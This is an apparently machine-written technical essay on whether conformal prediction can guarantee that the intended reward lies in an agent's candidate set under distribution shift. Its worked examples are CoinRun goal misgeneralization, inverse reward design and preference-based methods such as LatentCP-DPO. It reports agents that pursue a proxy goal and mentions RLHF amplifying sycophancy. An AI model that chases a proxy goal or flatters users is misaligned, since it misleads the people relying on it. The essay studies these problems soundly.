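# Whether coverage guarantees for a set of reward hypotheses can survive distribution shift

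## What would it mean to guarantee that the intended reward is among the candidates?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns what to do by trial and error. Its designers supply a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and training pushes the agent towards a policy (a way of choosing actions) that earns a high total reward. Agents end up in situations that the designers did not have in mind when they wrote the reward function.

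*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target over dirt paths and lawns. Her reward function favours quick routes and penalises grass. She forgets that lava exists, so the function gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimises the function as written may drive through it. A function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same driving on every map she tried. The paper proposes treating the written function as evidence about what she wants, and regarding reward functions that lead to similar behaviour on those maps as equally likely.

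An agent of this kind considers several reward functions, each of which it treats as possibly the one its designers intended. Each function is a reward hypothesis, or candidate reward, and together they form the candidate set. The intended reward is the function that correctly expresses what the designers want, including in situations they have not judged. Caution towards every candidate protects the designers only if the intended reward is one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method should not perform well unless the starting hypotheses include the true reward or something reasonably close to it.

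Statisticians have methods for building sets that have a proven probability of containing an unknown quantity. With such a method for rewards, designers could state the probability that the intended reward is among the candidates, whereas now they can only hope it is. But most of the proofs assume that new cases resemble old ones, and an agent most needs to be cautious when it meets something new.

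### The coin example

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that illustrates the difficulty. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

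In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) write the two possible goals as reward functions. R is 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′ is 1 when the agent first reaches the right end of the level. Otherwise both are 0. They are equal on the training levels, so a million more levels of the same sort would not distinguish them. On a level with the coin in the middle, R rewards only getting the coin, while R′ rewards only reaching the right end. R is the intended reward because the designers wanted the agent to collect coins, but nothing in the training levels shows this.

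In the game, a small change to the training levels can resolve the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues got much better results when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could handle coins placed anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. But someone has to think of moving the coin, and the coin stands in for features that nobody thought to vary.

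### Worst-case aggregation and the lower bound

Write V(π; R) for the total reward that policy π collects on average if R is the reward function. Worst-case aggregation means choosing the policy whose lowest value across the candidate set C is highest:

π_C = the policy π that maximises min { V(π; R) : R in C }

Suppose the coin sits on a ledge halfway along the level, off the direct route to the wall. Touching the coin ends the level, but touching the wall does not. If we ignore obstacles, three policies compare as follows when C = {R, R′}.

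| Policy | Value under R | Value under R′ | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run to the right end and stay there | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run to the right end, then come back for the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Worst-case aggregation picks the detour. If a pit blocks the way back, every single route is worth at most 0 under one of the two rewards. The agent's best option is then to toss a fair coin between the first two policies, which has an expected value of ½ under either reward.

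The argument for coverage, the probability that a set built from data contains the true value it is meant to contain, takes one line. Call the intended reward R*. If R* is in C, then

V(π; R*) ≥ min { V(π; R) : R in C }

because the lowest value in a collection cannot exceed any member of it. So if C contains R* with probability at least 1−α, where α is the failure rate the designers will tolerate, the worst-case value of the chosen policy is a lower bound on its true value with probability at least 1−α. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves the general version, for any hidden quantity on which the outcome depends. The proof does not care how the set came about. Whenever the set contains the truth the inequality holds, so the inequality is at least as probable as coverage. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds a reason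 to use this rule and no other: for a risk-averse decision maker who knows nothing about the truth except the set, choosing by the worst case is minimax optimal, meaning that no other rule offers a better guarantee.

If R* is not in C, the inequality gives no information. For example, if C contains only R′, the policy of running to the right end and staying there has a worst-case value of 1, but its true value on the ledge level is 0. The computed bound looks the same whether or not it is sound.

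Coverage alone is easy to guarantee, because the set of all reward functions is certain to contain R*. But for any policy, that set also contains functions that rate the policy terribly, so the worst-case bound is true but useless. Smaller sets can still make a robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a risk-averse robot that avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. A designer wants a set small enough to permit useful action but still likely to contain R*.

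The candidates also need a common zero, an issue that does not arise for an agent with a single reward function. If R′ is changed to give 5 for reaching the right end and 4 otherwise, it still ranks all policies the same way. But R now always gives the lower value, so R′ no longer affects the calculation and going straight to the coin counts as perfectly safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss several ways to set the zero, such as giving the starting state the same value under every candidate, and found that the choice substantially affected their robot's behaviour.

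The meaning of a coverage guarantee also depends on what the probability 1−α averages over. Simeone distinguishes coverage for each observation from coverage on average across observations. Conformal prediction, a standard way of getting coverage from data, provides the second kind. Suppose the coin is at the right in 95% of levels. A set that contained the correct answer on all of those levels and on none of the others would have 95% coverage, but it would fail whenever the coin was somewhere else.

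### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens to "success" when the coin moves. In the podcast episode AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he explains that model splintering occurs when the features or concepts underlying a goal or reward function break down. Concept extrapolation means extending such a concept to situations where its original form no longer holds.

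*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) attributes splintering to the way human concepts work. Outside mathematics, they refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and coincided with everything else that mattered about death. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. A police AI using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for causing deaths. Doctors adopted brain death as the definition instead, and future medicine may force another change. By the paper's criterion, a good extrapolation preserves as much of the concept's meaning as possible, but this leaves open how to measure that. The paper uses the terms value splintering and value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or a reward function.

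In the training levels, an agent that succeeds touches the coin, reaches the right end, and stands next to a tall wall. Langosco and colleagues considered the wall as a third possible goal and needed further experiments to set it aside, so listing only the coin and the right end as candidates is already a human simplification. Armstrong makes the same point in the AXRP interview with pictures of one handwritten digit above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would sort the pictures equally well, and only new pictures show which of these features can vary independently.

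Splintering comes in degrees. Armstrong's examples range from a car in a new colour, which is plainly still a car, to a change in one's basic picture of the world. Sometimes an old concept has one clear successor, as energy did after relativity. Temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. The second case is awkward for any coverage guarantee, because coverage presupposes that there is a true reward for the set to contain. The designers of the coin game could say immediately which reward they intended if asked, but where a concept has two reasonable successors, there may be no single intended reward until somebody decides. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that values split in this way. For example, a system learns "transparency" as giving clear explanations, and later it matters whether those explanations are faithful to what the system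 does, a distinction nobody had drawn during training. The argument rests on examples and does not establish how often such splits occur.

### Exchangeability and two kinds of shift

Statisticians describe the moved coin in terms of exchangeability. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be cases, each consisting of a level and the correct judgement of what counts as success in it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the cases as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one level generator are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed stock of levels. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train language models against the worst case over a set of relative rewards, and they prove coverage for that set assuming exchangeability and a correct model of how people choose.

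*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that exchangeable cases must all have the same distribution, but identical distributions don't guarantee exchangeability. If a generator delivered every level twice in a row, each level would have the same distribution, yet reordering would break up the pairs. Moving the coin violates even the requirement of identical distributions. A coin in the middle has probability zero in the training levels and positive probability in the new one, so a level with the coin there would be recognizable as new even after all the levels were shuffled together. If the generator had moved the coin in 2% of levels from the start and continued to do so, exchangeability would hold, and a moved coin would be a rare but familiar case.

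Exchangeability can fail for different reasons. Write x for the features of a case, y for its correct label, p for the old distribution and q for the new one. Under covariate shift, different situations occur but the correct label for each stays the same, so q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x). Under concept shift, the relation between labels and the features the learner uses changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). The strict definition of concept shift also requires q(x) = p(x), though many discussions drop this requirement. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives everyday examples of both. Two social media platforms may carry different posts, but a given post expresses much the same sentiment on either, which is covariate shift. Whether a news article counts as local or world news depends on where the newspaper is, so the same articles can have different labels in another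 city, which is concept shift.

Moving the coin can be covariate shift or concept shift, depending on which features the input includes. Let x be the whole screen and y whether the agent is at the coin. New screens appear, but the intended reward still gives each possible screen the same label, so this is covariate shift. Now let x be only whether the agent is at the right end. In training, this feature determines the label, and an agent at the right end is at the coin with probability 1. If the coin is then equally likely to be in any of ten places, including the right end, that probability falls to 1/10. For a learner that relies on this feature, moving the coin is concept shift.

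Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows that this is a general hazard, because discarding part of x can break the covariate shift property. Tasche also proves that, if the new distribution gives no weight to situations that were impossible under the old one, the reduced features keep the property exactly when they carry all the information about the label that the full features do under the old distribution. "At the right end" meets this condition on the training levels, where it predicts the label perfectly. But the assumption about the new distribution fails, because that distribution includes screens with the coin in the middle, which had probability zero in training.

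*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) also finds a problem where new situations lie outside the range of the old ones. A common measure of concept shift is the average disagreement between the old labelling rule and the new one. In those situations the old distribution leaves its labelling rule arbitrary, so the average has no definite value and can't be estimated from samples. The training levels therefore could not show that the intended reward never changed. The claim is true because of what "intended reward" means, since the designers' wish already applied to a coin in the middle before anyone put one there. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help to choose between the candidates either, because R′ is just as fixed a rule over screens as R is.

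### The question

A coverage guarantee can apply to the whole reward function or only to its value in the next situation. If a set of reward functions contains R, it still contains R after the coin moves. But R and R′ fit the training levels equally well, so something besides those levels has to justify confidence that R is in the set. If the set instead contains possible reward values for the next situation, the probability that it includes the correct value depends on how that situation arises, and can change when the distribution of situations changes.

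Let P be the distribution of familiar situations and Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones. Suppose a method uses data drawn from P to build a set that provably contains the truth with probability at least 1−α when the next situation also comes from P. Which assumptions about how P and Q are related would let this guarantee hold, perhaps with a somewhat larger α, when the next situation comes from Q? For a deployed agent, such an assumption is useful only if its designers have reason to believe it before anyone has labelled a case from Q.

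## How does conformal prediction earn its guarantee, and can it cover a whole reward function?

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single prediction with a set of labels that has a proven probability of containing the correct one. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model, although a poor model leads to large sets. The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps some labelled cases, called the calibration data, out of training and uses them to estimate how large the model's errors tend to be.

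Suppose the designers of the coin game label screens with 1 if the agent has just got the coin and 0 otherwise. They have 99 calibration screens, and they want a set that contains the correct label of the next screen with probability at least 90%, so α = 0.1. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a model to the training screens. For each screen x and label y, the model gives a probability g(y | x).
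2. Choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a proposed label fits what the model predicts for a case. A simple choice is s(x, y) = 1 − g(y | x).
3. Compute the score of each calibration screen with its correct label, and sort the 99 scores.
4. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold q, where n is the number of calibration cases and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score.
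5. For a new screen, keep every label that scores no higher than q.

If the 90th score is 0.6, the set keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.4. A screen that the model rates 95% likely to be a success gets the set {1}, and a screen rated 55% likely gets {0, 1}. When labels are numbers, the usual score is the distance between the label and the prediction, and the set is an interval extending q on either side of the prediction. Barber's *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* lists several other scores, including one that divides this distance by an estimate of the local noise, so that intervals are wider where predictions are less reliable. All these scores give the same coverage guarantee, but some give much smaller sets than others.

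### Why the 90th score is enough

The proof is a matter of counting. The calibration screens played no part in fitting the model, so if they and the new screen are exchangeable, their 100 scores are exchangeable too. Assume that no two scores are equal. Then the score of the new screen with its correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct label exactly when this score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens exactly when its rank among all 100 is at most 90. So

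P(the set contains the correct label) = P(rank ≤ 90) = 90/100.

For other values of n and α, the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never below 1−α, and ties can only raise it. The formula uses n+1 to count the new case. With 100 calibration screens and a 90% target, the 90th score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the rule uses the 91st.

Scores from the training screens would make the threshold too low, because a model usually fits its own training data better than new data. A non-trivial set also requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration screens, which is nine for α = 0.1. With only eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* treats the threshold as infinite in such cases, so the method returns every possible label.

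The proof assumes only that the screens are exchangeable. A model that equates success with reaching the right end of the level would make no errors on calibration screens from ordinary levels, so conformal prediction would give it small prediction sets and a valid guarantee for more screens of the same kind.

### Marginal, PAC and conditional coverage

The guarantee so far is marginal, meaning the 90% is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. If designers repeated the procedure many times, each time with 99 fresh calibration screens and one new screen, at least 90% of the sets would contain the correct label.

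In practice, people calibrate once and then use the threshold for a long time, so they care about the coverage their particular calibration set gives. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that for independent draws without ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(90, 10). Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets would give coverage below 90%, and about 6% would give coverage below 85%.

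A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee deals with this by bounding the error with probability at least 1−δ over the data drawn. Designers get one by raising the threshold. With 99 calibration screens and δ = 0.05, they must set it at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage.

This calculation needs independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeability. For example, the designers might have a fixed stock of 100 levels, with one screen from each, and randomly draw 99 for calibration, leaving one for testing. The cases are exchangeable, so marginal coverage is 90%. But the calibration levels determine which level is left, so coverage given the calibration data is either 0 or 1, and it is 0 in one draw out of ten.

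Both guarantees still allow a set to fail on every level with a moved coin, as in the earlier 95% example. Conditional coverage would rule this out, since it requires a coverage probability of at least 1−α for each situation x. If there are only a few types of situation, designers can achieve it by computing a separate threshold for each type from the calibration cases of that type. If they made "coin away from the right end" a type, it would have no calibration cases, and the method would return {0, 1} for every such screen, which is correct but uninformative. However, somebody would have to think of the type in advance, and for features that vary continuously, no method can achieve useful coverage at every point without assumptions about the distribution.

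### The reward in one situation

When the target is a reward, the easiest choice of "new case" is one new situation together with its reward label, as in the example above. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict how people would judge a response, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model normally gives one number per response, with no sign of how reliable that number is.

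The reward model in this method predicts several quantiles of the human rating, which divide the scale into segments that should be equally likely to contain it. The nonconformity score is the number of adjacent segments the method must join, starting from the narrowest stretch, to include the human rating. Calibration on a held-out 20% of the training data then gives an interval that contains the next rating with probability at least 1−α. When the language model trains on these rewards, responses with wide intervals get less weight.

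This guarantee is sound for one label, but the label is a rating from a dataset, such as a helpfulness score. The interval covers the intended reward only to the extent that the ratings reflect it. The main experiments measure prediction accuracy, not coverage, on the half of the responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. On that half of the UltraFeedback dataset, the method explained 79.4% of the variance in ratings, against 77.0% for the best alternative. Pan and colleagues warn that severe distribution shift during training may make the intervals less reliable. The calibration data come from the original distribution, while training changes which responses the language model writes.

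### Every situation at once

Covering each label separately does not guarantee covering the whole function. Statisticians distinguish pointwise coverage, which applies to each point of a function separately, from simultaneous coverage, which applies to all points together. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (2021) explains that simultaneous coverage implies pointwise coverage, but the reverse need not hold. A set of reward functions built from separate label sets contains R only if every label set contains R's label. An agent that compares long plans needs something close to simultaneous coverage, because a plan passes through many situations and one wrong label can make a terrible plan look good.

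Suppose the designers want to cover m = 50 new screens. If each set has 90% coverage and the calibration data are plentiful, the events are nearly independent, and the probability that all 50 sets are correct is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. The standard remedy is a union bound: the probability that at least one set fails is no greater than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. To keep this sum at 0.1, each set may fail with probability at most 0.1/50 = 0.002. By the earlier formula, a non-trivial set then needs at least

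n = m/α − 1 = 50/0.1 − 1 = 499

calibration cases. Even with 499, the threshold is the single highest calibration score, so one odd screen can determine the size of all 50 sets.

More careful counting only slightly reduces the number of calibration cases needed. If the threshold is the highest of n calibration scores, all m new scores are below it exactly when the highest of all n+m scores belongs to a calibration case. Without ties, this has probability n/(n+m), which reaches 90% at n = 450 when m = 50. For any fixed n, the probability falls towards zero as m grows, so with infinitely many situations the method fails unless designers can assume some structure.

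Knowing something about the reward function's structure can help a great deal. If the designers knew that the reward depended only on which of 50 kinds of object the agent touched, 50 correct labels, one for each kind, would determine the whole function. But then the assumption itself, not conformal prediction, would rule out R′, which depends on where the agent is.

The calculation also assumes that the 50 screens are exchangeable with the calibration screens. This assumption fails for screens with the coin on a ledge, so the guarantee does not extend to them, no matter how many ordinary screens it covers at once.

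### Objects richer than a label

Conformal prediction can avoid the union bound because its labels don't have to be single numbers. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) use it to cover entire probability distributions. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, each a candidate for the true one. Their data are 3,113 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI, for which 100 people judged whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree, so the correct answer for a pair is a distribution over the three labels.

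The method is the same as before, with a distribution in place of the label. A model predicts how the judgements will divide, the score is the distance between the predicted and actual distributions, and the credal set for a new pair contains every distribution within the threshold distance of the prediction. With 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing, average coverage over ten random splits met or exceeded its target.

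This works because every calibration case includes the kind of object the set must contain. A dataset with one person's answer per pair would not include it, and even 100 answers per pair would only approximate it. If the calibration data contain approximate distributions, the theorem covers the next approximate distribution but not the true one. To cover the true one, Javanmardi and colleagues assume that label error changes the score by less than ε with probability at least 1−δ. They calibrate at the stricter failure rate (α−δ)/(1−δ) and add ε to the threshold. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stricter rate is about 5.3%.

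In their simulations, sets built from noisy labels still nearly always reached the coverage target for the true distribution, since noise tends to raise the threshold. They state that this is not guaranteed and that how to choose ε and δ for a real problem is an open question. A credal set gives more information than a label, but it still covers only the answer in a single situation, here the distribution for one sentence pair.

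### Reward functions as draws

The same approach can in principle cover a whole function, if each calibration case is a whole function. Suppose a model reads a written brief for a game and predicts its reward function. Given n earlier games with known reward functions, let the score of each game be the largest error of the prediction over all situations. With threshold q, the set for a new game is

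C = { R : |R(x) − R̂(x)| ≤ q for every situation x }

where R̂ is the predicted function. The proof from ranks applies unchanged, and for α = 0.1 nine games are enough, even if each game has infinitely many situations. There is no union bound, because each function contributes a single score.

Engineers already use sets of this kind. Patel and Tewari (2026), in *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces*, consider models that predict the solution of a physical equation, such as the heat equation, from its inputs. Each case pairs an input with its solution, which is a function. A computer can store only part of a solution, so they assume a bound on how rough solutions can be and widen the threshold to allow for the rest. They then choose the design that does best in the worst case over the set, as a cautious agent would do with a set of rewards. *Split Conformal Prediction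 in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (2025) similarly extends a guarantee for values on a grid to the continuous function, with an extra margin that shrinks as the grid becomes finer.

Patel and Tewari's theorem needs an independent sample of solved equations from the same distribution as the new one, which numerical solvers can supply. A designer with one intended reward has no comparable sample. A million labelled screens give a million values of one reward function, so they count as a single, partly observed draw, and that draw is the function the set is supposed to cover. The designer knows no other reward functions exchangeable with it, so the formula returns an infinite threshold and the set of all reward functions. R and R′ can't serve as the sample either, because they are guesses about the same draw.

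To borrow rewards from their earlier games, the designers would have to believe that the coin game's reward is exchangeable with those rewards, which is doubtful if they built the game to try out a new kind of goal. They would also need to know the earlier rewards in both ordinary and strange situations. If they had checked those rewards only on ordinary levels, the scores would measure errors only where R and R′ agree. A bound like Patel and Tewari's could fill the gap, but it would have to limit how far two rewards that agree on ordinary levels can differ elsewhere. R and R′ differ by the full range of the reward, so any bound that holds for both would rule out neither.

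### Many users or many tasks

A population of rewards is more plausible when an agent serves many people. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) studies the matching statistical problem of predicting an observation on a new subject from several observations on each of several other subjects. The subjects have to be exchangeable. Pooling all the observations does not work, because those on the same subject resemble each other and the new one is not exchangeable with them.

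*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an existing method uses this assumption. The method gives each of K calibration groups a total weight of 1/(K+1), however many observations the group contains, and assigns the new group's share to an infinite score. For α = 0.1, the set is therefore trivial unless K is at least nine, so eight users would not be enough even with a million ratings each.

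Their own method also uses the first few observations from the new group. Adding these directly to the calibration data would break the symmetry between groups, because the new group has a fixed number of observations while the sizes of the other groups were determined differently. So the method picks a larger group at random, assigns its size to the new group, and drops the chosen group from calibration. It uses half of the early observations to adapt the predictions to the new group and the rest for calibration.

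For an assistant that learns from ratings, the early observations could be a new user's first ten ratings. The theorem would then require that users are exchangeable, that the number of ratings from each earlier user is unrelated to that user's tastes, and that each user's ratings are independent draws from one distribution. The second condition may fail if enthusiastic users rate more often. The third fails if the new user starts asking for unfamiliar things, so having many users does not solve the problem of shift.

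These methods cover a new user's next rating, which is still a single label. Their guarantees also hold only on average over users, so someone with unusual tastes may get much less than 90% coverage. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) has the same limitation for tasks. Its method needs only a few labelled examples from a new task, but it assumes the new task is exchangeable with earlier ones, and coverage holds only on average across tasks.

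All of these methods need someone to supply the values that the set must cover, as ratings, distributions or complete functions. People more often reveal what they want by choosing one option over another, which does not directly give a reward value. Liu and colleagues connect choices to rewards by assuming a forward model, a rule that gives the probability of each observable choice for each possible reward.

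## Can a reward nobody observes be covered using only human choices?

Suppose the designers of the coin game show people two clips from the same level and ask which one went better. The answers don't include reward labels, so the designers can't compute nonconformity scores for the reward directly. *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) proposes LatentCP for hidden quantities like this reward. The method builds a conformal set for the answer, then keeps every reward that would make an answer in that set sufficiently likely.

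Here, each case has a context X (a pair of clips), a hidden quantity θ (the difference between their rewards) and a response Y (the clip that somebody chose). LatentCP assumes that the pairs (X, θ) are exchangeable across cases and that, given these pairs, the responses are independent draws from the forward model. It doesn't require specifying how θ varies across cases, which a Bayesian method would have to assume or estimate.

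### From responses to hidden quantities

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a failure rate α for the hidden quantity and a smaller failure rate γ for the response.
2. Use the calibration responses to build a conformal set that contains the next response with probability at least 1−γ.
3. For each candidate θ, use the forward model to compute the probability of a response outside this set.
4. Keep θ if that probability is at most γ/α.

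The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average. Let M be the probability that the forward model, with the true θ of the new case, assigns to responses outside the conformal set. M differs from case to case, but its average is the overall probability that the next response falls outside the set, which is at most γ. The method drops the true θ only if M exceeds γ/α, so

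P(the true θ is dropped) = P(M > γ/α) ≤ E[M] / (γ/α) ≤ γ / (γ/α) = α.

With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, for example, the cut-off is 0.25. If the method dropped the true θ in more than a fifth of cases, and people's responses fell outside the conformal set more than a quarter of the time in those cases, then more than 5% of all responses would fall outside, which the conformal guarantee rules out.

Two values of θ that give the same response probabilities are always either both included in the set or both excluded. In one of the simulations by Zheng and colleagues, responses depended only on θ², so no amount of data could distinguish θ from −θ. LatentCP kept both and met its 90% coverage target. Methods that guessed one θ from each response and treated the guesses as labels often missed the target in settings like this.

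The designers can also combine several values of γ. For each value, they divide the probability outside the conformal set by γ. At the true θ, this ratio averages at most 1, which makes it an e-value. A weighted average of these ratios is also an e-value, so keeping every θ whose weighted average is at most 1/α preserves the guarantee. The designers must choose the weights without looking at the calibration data. Combining two values of γ gave smaller sets than the best single value in only one of four simulated settings.

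When the target is hidden, it is hard to notice that a guarantee has failed. Zheng and colleagues also applied LatentCP to 1,689 large California wildfires, treating the number of fires in each area as the response and the underlying fire rate as hidden. They calibrated on 2008–2015 and tested on 2016–2023. Tuning γ made the sets 11.1% smaller on average, but the true rates are unknown, so nobody can count how many sets contained them. Similarly, designers who learn from human choices can check whether a set contained the next choice, but not whether it contained the reward.

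### Reward gaps under the Bradley–Terry model

To apply LatentCP to language models, Liu and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a common forward model for choices between two options. It says that

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)),

where u_A and u_B are the rewards of A and B. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's advantage grows. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, so choices can reveal only relative rewards. This is enough for picking the better of two responses to one prompt. It does not show whether both are good or both are terrible.

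Take α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05 again. A candidate gap stays in if it gives at most 25% probability to choices outside the conformal set. There are two main cases:

- If the conformal set holds only "A preferred", the gap must make A the choice at least 75% of the time. This requires u_A − u_B ≥ ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. There is no upper limit.
- If the conformal set holds both outcomes, no gap gives any probability to choices outside it, so every gap stays in.

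An empty conformal set would exclude every gap, so Liu and colleagues keep every gap in that case too. The reward set therefore either gives a minimum advantage for one option or gives no information.

Conformal sets often contain both possible choices when people are hard to predict. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used a small language model to predict the human choices between pairs of responses in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and it got about 60% of them right. At a 90% coverage target, the conformal sets contained 1.66 of the two possible choices on average, so at least 66% of the pairs got a set with both. A reward set built from any set with both choices would contain every possible reward gap between the two responses.

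### When the forward model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about people, and Liu and colleagues prove how much coverage can suffer if it is inaccurate. Let Δ be the average distance between the real choice probabilities and those that the model derives from the true rewards. For two options, this distance is just the difference in the probability of choosing A. The conformal set still misses at most a fraction γ of real choices, but the model may assign up to γ + Δ on average to choices outside it. Markov's inequality then gives

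P(the true relative reward is dropped) ≤ α(1 + Δ/γ).

With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, an average error of five percentage points (Δ = 0.05) doubles the bound from 20% to 40%. At Δ = 0.2 the bound reaches 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A larger γ gives more protection but a weaker conclusion about the rewards, as the table shows for α = 0.2.

| γ | Minimum gap if the conformal set holds only "A preferred" | Miscoverage bound if Δ = 0 | Miscoverage bound if Δ = 0.05 |
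|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.94 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 2.20 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 20% | 30% |

People's choices can depart from the model in several ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities matter in different comparisons. Annotators also differ from one another, and the paper cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal what types of annotator there are, so rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

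*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which circular preferences lead to misleading rewards. Among four responses, a, b, c and d, b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures would imply that b beats c more than 99% of the time, but it wins only 36%. When a and b are grouped against c and d, the average log-odds of the choices favour a and b, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are higher on average for c and d.

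Random errors seem to reduce coverage much less than the bound allows. Liu and colleagues took real prompts with six responses each, assigned a reward to each response, and simulated rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the sets contain the assigned rewards at least 70% of the time, and the actual figure was 97.5%. The researchers then swapped two neighbouring responses in up to 10% of the rankings. This could lower the guarantee to 40%, but actual coverage was 98.0%. One reason is that noisier rankings led to larger conformal sets, which grew from about 53 to 57 of the 720 possible rankings.

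This test does not cover systematic mistakes. Suppose people judging the coin game see only the last second of each clip, and so prefer whichever character ends up by the wall. Their choices would be consistent and easy to predict. The conformal set would contain only the wrong answer, and LatentCP would rate the wrong clip as better by at least 1.10. Adding more clips judged the same way would reinforce the error.

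### Training a language model on the sets

LatentCP-DPO, the full method of Liu and colleagues, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Instead, the language model's probabilities for two responses imply a reward gap between them. The researchers first train a pilot model on some of the labelled preferences and use the rest for calibration. They then build reward sets for new, unlabelled prompts and train the final model to do as well as possible in the worst case over those sets.

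Training here maximises the lowest expected log-likelihood of people's choices, a measure of how well the model predicts them. This worst case differs from the worst-case aggregation an agent would use to choose an action, so coverage does not directly give a lower bound on the reward for the model's responses. Liu and colleagues prove a separate bound on the shortfall in reward, under further assumptions about the data and the class of policies.

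Their main experiment used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt, of which they kept six. They trained the pilot on 3,000 prompts and calibrated on 1,500, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. They trained the final models, based on Qwen3-8B, on a few thousand prompts without labels. They then built conformal sets of rankings for 3,000 test prompts, using a fresh calibration sample. Averaged over 50 coverage targets from 75% to 95% and three training runs, the sets for LatentCP-DPO held 372 of the 720 possible rankings, 2.78% fewer than the 383 for ordinary DPO. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 66.6% against 66.5%.

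Even the better sets still held 437 rankings at 90% coverage, about 61% of the total. The share of prompts with at least one pair of responses in the same order in every ranking in the set depended heavily on γ. It was only 0.15% with γ = 0.01 and 28% with γ = 0.28. The comparison measures only coverage of rankings, because Nectar contains no true rewards to check the reward sets against.

The method's caution helped more when some of the labels were wrong. In a test on HelpSteer2, the researchers flipped 20% of the training preferences at random. Between the fourth and eighth passes through the data, ordinary DPO's test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1% as it fitted the false labels, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%.

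Caution also creates a bias that more unlabelled prompts cannot remove. In the example with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, if the conformal set contains only "A preferred", the worst-case objective is highest when the model predicts A with probability 75%. This target stays the same even if people choose A 95% of the time. If the set contains both outcomes, the target is 50%.

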